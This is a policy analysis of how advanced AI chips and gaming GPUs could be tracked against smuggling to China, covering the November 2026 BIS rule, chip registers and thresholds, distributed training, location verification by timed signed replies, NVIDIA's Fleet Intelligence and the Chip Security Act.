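The newest rules on resale are part of a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. The rule covers data centres that serve Chinese companies, as well as five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within one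 of those countries, has required a licence since 19 November. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the Commerce Department can designate more countries.

The words "within one of those countries" matter for hardware that has already left its first buyer. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026) reports that in October a company called Runli advertised 80 servers that it said were in Malaysia and could go to Russia through Hong Kong. Nobody has confirmed that the servers exist. If they do, transferring them within Malaysia now legally requires an American licence, although the United States may struggle to enforce that against a reseller based in China.

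A supplier doesn't need this licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but it must then send BIS a monthly report. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the report must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users, the export category, the product name and stock code, its performance, the quantity and the date. Serial numbers are not on the list, so if an official found one of these servers in Shanghai and read its label, the monthly reports alone would not show who had bought it. The official would have to ask the maker. Gigabyte refused to name its customer when Bloomberg asked, but a maker that needs export licences would find it harder to refuse BIS.

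The rule also requires exporters to find out what checks a foreign data centre carries out on its own customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This checks who uses the hardware but doesn't confirm which building it is in. No comparable rule requires board partners to check the addresses that gamers enter on warranty forms.

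No law seems to require board partners to pool their customer files. The monthly reports give BIS sales data from several suppliers, but only for advanced chips sold to American-owned recipients in the five countries.

The US Export Administration Regulations have long required exporters to keep transaction records, such as contracts and invoices, for five years and to produce them if BIS asks. They require an exporter to keep a list of serial numbers if it made one, but do not generally require it to make one. A Taiwanese board partner that ships unrestricted gaming cards from an Asian factory to Warsaw may fall outside these regulations.

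Data-protection law limits what a partner can do with its records. The invented owner who posted her broken card from Potsdam gave the partner her address for a repair. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the partner can use it only for the purposes it stated or for compatible ones, and mapping GPUs is unlikely to count as compatible. The partner must also delete her details when it no longer needs them, which conflicts with keeping them for the life of the card. A European law requiring disclosure would give the partner a legal ground to hand over the address, but an order from an American agency would not be enough by itself. The GDPR covers people, so companies have much less protection. The site address of a firm with 2,000 cards is not personal data, though the name and telephone number of the employee who filed the claim usually are.

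Some of the November rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its export regulations did not cover sales of computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill, not yet law, to extend its authority. The firm is more doubtful about the remote access provisions than about the licences for the five countries.

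### Who would report to a register

A chip register would replace these partial duties with a single duty to report when somebody possesses a chip, transfers it or takes it out of use. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald for stopping chip smuggling. Scher and colleagues (2025) separately propose an international agreement on AI that would require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered and monitored.

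Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for following chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because the narrow supply chain for AI chips leaves few places to watch and because developers may be able to link many modest sites into one training run. Monitoring would start with officials counting chips as they leave the factories, or with inspectors checking owners' declarations. Security cameras or on-chip mechanisms would show whether the chips stayed where their owners had declared them.

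A false or missing entry in a mandatory register would presumably be an offence, whereas failing to register a warranty is not. A second-hand buyer who had to register a chip would also have a reason to ask whether the seller had done so, as used-car buyers do. But an owner who secretly sent servers abroad could leave them in the register and use copied labels to pass an inspection.

Malaysia may be moving towards a limited form of mandatory reporting. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then compare the number of GPUs a site imported with the power it draws, without reading serial numbers.

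### Would gaming cards count?

Scher and Thiergart suggest treating only certain chips as AI chips, as US export controls do. Those controls use a score called total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 15,840 for 16-bit arithmetic. The RTX 4090 peaks at about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 5,280.

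The strictest export category covers chips that score at least 4,800, and chips that score at least 1,600 and pack a lot of performance into a small area, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The RTX 4090 passes the first test. Most gaming cards fall outside the category because the rules have exempted chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. A register that copied these definitions would therefore leave out all but the fastest gaming cards.

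A register of clusters would also need a minimum cluster size. The table shows three thresholds as numbers of RTX 4090s, calculated from the TPP scores above.

| Threshold | Status | H100s | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of clusters, Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 16 | 48 |
| Data centres serving Chinese companies, November 2026 rule | In force | About 750 | About 2,270 |
| Cluster reporting under a 2023 US executive order | Ended January 2025 | About 100,000 | About 300,000 |

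If gaming cards counted, a site with 2,000 RTX 4090s would be at about 42 times the first threshold. A site with 200 would be at about four times the threshold, though it would send a board partner only about one visible repair claim a year at a high fault rate. The owner of the 2,000 cards could stay under the threshold by splitting them among fifty sites of forty, or by buying a model that the register didn't treat as an AI chip.

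The November rule may already reach individual cards in the five countries. On a literal reading, someone who sells a used RTX 4090 in Kuala Lumpur is transferring an advanced chip within Malaysia. Some licence exceptions remain, and BIS may never have meant a rule written for servers to cover such a sale.

The main objection to including gaming cards is privacy. A register with no minimum size would give the government the home addresses of people who bought a graphics card to play games, and that data could leak, as ZOTAC's and MSI's repair files did in 2024. Supporters can reply that a threshold of 48 RTX 4090s would exempt almost every household, and that location checks need not be precise. Scher and Thiergart note that an on-chip mechanism might reveal only a chip's general location, without giving inspectors access to the building.

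That is a good answer for gamers, but it is less convincing for an animation studio with sixty RTX 4090s, which would have to report its equipment despite having nothing to do with AI training. Rahman considers the burden on such businesses low because rendering farms fall well below his proposed memory limit. But that limit counts only high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which data-centre chips use, while gaming cards use GDDR. The studio would still exceed the limit on computing power, which he would keep. Raising the computing-power limit would spare the studio but also make it easier to hide a cluster.

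### Older chips and distributed training

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tested how well a threshold of 16 H100s would work. He simulated a developer who spreads a training run over many sites, each below the threshold, connected by ordinary internet lines of 100 megabits per second. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed, average them and continue. This greatly reduces the traffic between sites but wastes some of the computing, because the copies drift apart.

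In the simulation, 34 sites with 16 GH200 chips each, or 544 chips in total, could complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers. The hardware for all the sites would cost about $31 million. If the chips failed at 0.5% a year, the middle estimate for gaming cards, the 34 sites would have about three faults a year, far too few for a maker to notice from repair claims. Matching the computing used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model would take 625 sites and about $441 million.

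These are estimates, and those for larger runs are more speculative. Rahman estimated the efficiency losses from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. The largest published run of this kind trained a model of about 72 billion parameters, using far less computing power than his larger scenarios assume. He also assumes that the developer has up to two years and enough training data.

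A register helps against such a run because spreading it out takes more hardware. At 100 megabits per second, a distributed run costs about three times as much as one in a single cluster, so the developer has more chips to obtain and conceal. Rahman rates a register combined with location verification as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states. These ratings are his judgement and do not come from the simulator. They also cover the two measures together, so they don't show how effective a register would be alone.

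The biggest gap is hardware bought before the register existed. Rahman writes that current hardware has no on-chip location checks, and that nobody can add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware. Some older chips are also very useful to an evader. In his scenarios the best choice is often the 80 GB A100, because it is cheap, plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. A site could have fifty of them and stay just below the computing power of 16 H100s.

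Recent methods can combine different GPU models in one training run, so a developer could register its new GPUs, declare a run within the legal limit, and then use undeclared A100s to exceed it. An inspector who visited the registered site would still find every registered chip there.

Rahman's proposed memory limit would require registration of any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of HBM, the amount in 16 H100s. Fifty A100s, with 4,000 gigabytes, would exceed it. He estimates that under the limit a developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly 50% more. But the limit works only if somebody knows about the older chips, and it wouldn't cover gaming cards. A site with 47 RTX 4090s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, or twice that if a workshop has converted them to 48 GB each, and none of it is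 HBM.

It is unclear how well such a site would work. Rahman's lists of hardware contain only data-centre chips. RTX 4090s have no fast direct link to one another, so a model would probably train more slowly across many of them than on 16 H100s with the same total speed.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification could find a chip whose owner reports nothing, provided that the chip can reply to a server's message. In the version Rahman describes, from a 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne, a server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time taken limits how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light.

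Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after ten milliseconds. Light travels 3,000 km in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, which is well within that distance, but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore and would need at least 25 milliseconds for a reply.

A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. If the answer takes forty milliseconds, the chip may be in Shanghai, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur on a poor connection. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near the right place more easily than it can prove that the chip has left. Rahman also expects missing reports to be useful, because many chips going silent at the same time would alert the authorities.

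Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer location checks on time while the chip ran in China. Extracting the key takes far more skill than moving a serial-number sticker. They also mention adding a second processor alongside chips already in use, which might partly solve the problem for older hardware, but an owner hiding a chip would not volunteer for the upgrade.

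### Huang's testimony and Fleet Intelligence

At the Senate hearing in December, Huang also conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing NVIDIA chips into China. According to The Korea Times, he said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He argued that the supply chain was too complicated to track and that NVIDIA had never knowingly diverted its technology. The company has long maintained that resellers of systems built with its chips are responsible for obeying the export rules.

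Senators of both parties were unconvinced. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, had opened the hearing by asking whether such companies could be trusted with the technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to tag every chip leaving the United States so that officials could see which country it goes to.

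Huang's description fits the rack in Shanghai better than the Super Micro allegations. In the Super Micro case, the company suspected of diverting the servers bought them directly from the server maker, so NVIDIA would have had to trace only two sales.

NVIDIA had already begun to change its approach three days before the hearing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the company will require its neocloud customers outside the United States, whose main business is renting out GPUs, to adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track the location of processors for US government audits. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Huang's prepared testimony also described the software, along with two new posts, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence.

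Neither article explains how Fleet Intelligence works out where a processor is, or what happens if a customer switches it off. If it relies on the network address of the customer's computer, it would be easier to fool than a timed and signed reply. The requirement applies to the neoclouds, not to whoever ends up with their hardware, such as a buyer in Shenzhen, and it doesn't cover gaming cards in people's homes. If 500 GPUs suddenly stopped reporting, NVIDIA would at least know which customer to ask.

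### The Chip Security Act

Huang's claim that tracking is too complicated also conflicts with what NVIDIA reportedly told a member of Congress. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way of showing that they have not been diverted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

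The bill was not yet law in early December. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November. Shortly before the hearing, Scott approved its inclusion in the final package, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

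The Commerce Department could carry out the Act without any chip reporting its own position, although the Act's supporters talk of tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable mechanisms. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that these audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give an owner time to prepare. An owner could, for example, set up dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

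The department would have one year after enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would also have to write a rule requiring reports whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there are signs of tampering. The bill would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which would amount to a chip register. The requirement would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover an A100 that stays with the company that bought it in 2021.

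### Comparing the three

No public study seems to have priced all three methods, so the cost row compares the work each would involve.

| | After-sale records | Chip register | Location verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly all new cards in shipment lists; few users' addresses | Chips and sites above a legal threshold, if owners report | Chips with a working mechanism, probably new data-centre models |
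| Cost | Low for makers, which already keep them; higher for investigators who follow up false leads | Reports at each transfer, plus inspections | Changes to chips or firmware, plus servers to time the replies |
| Ease of deception | Easy: the owner avoids the maker | Harder: the owner must break the law, but copied labels can help | Hard unless somebody extracts the chip's key |
| Cards already sold | Covered, if the maker still has the lists | Covered only if owners declare them | Mostly not covered |

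A new register could use shipment lists to check owners' declarations of older chips. If server makers' lists showed that a company had bought 800 A100s and the company declared none, an official would know to ask the company about them. If the company said it had sold them in 2023, it would have to name the buyer. This would work much less well for gaming cards, whose shipment lists usually end at a distributor. The checks would also have to happen soon, because an exporter that sold A100s in 2021 may already be allowed to discard its records.
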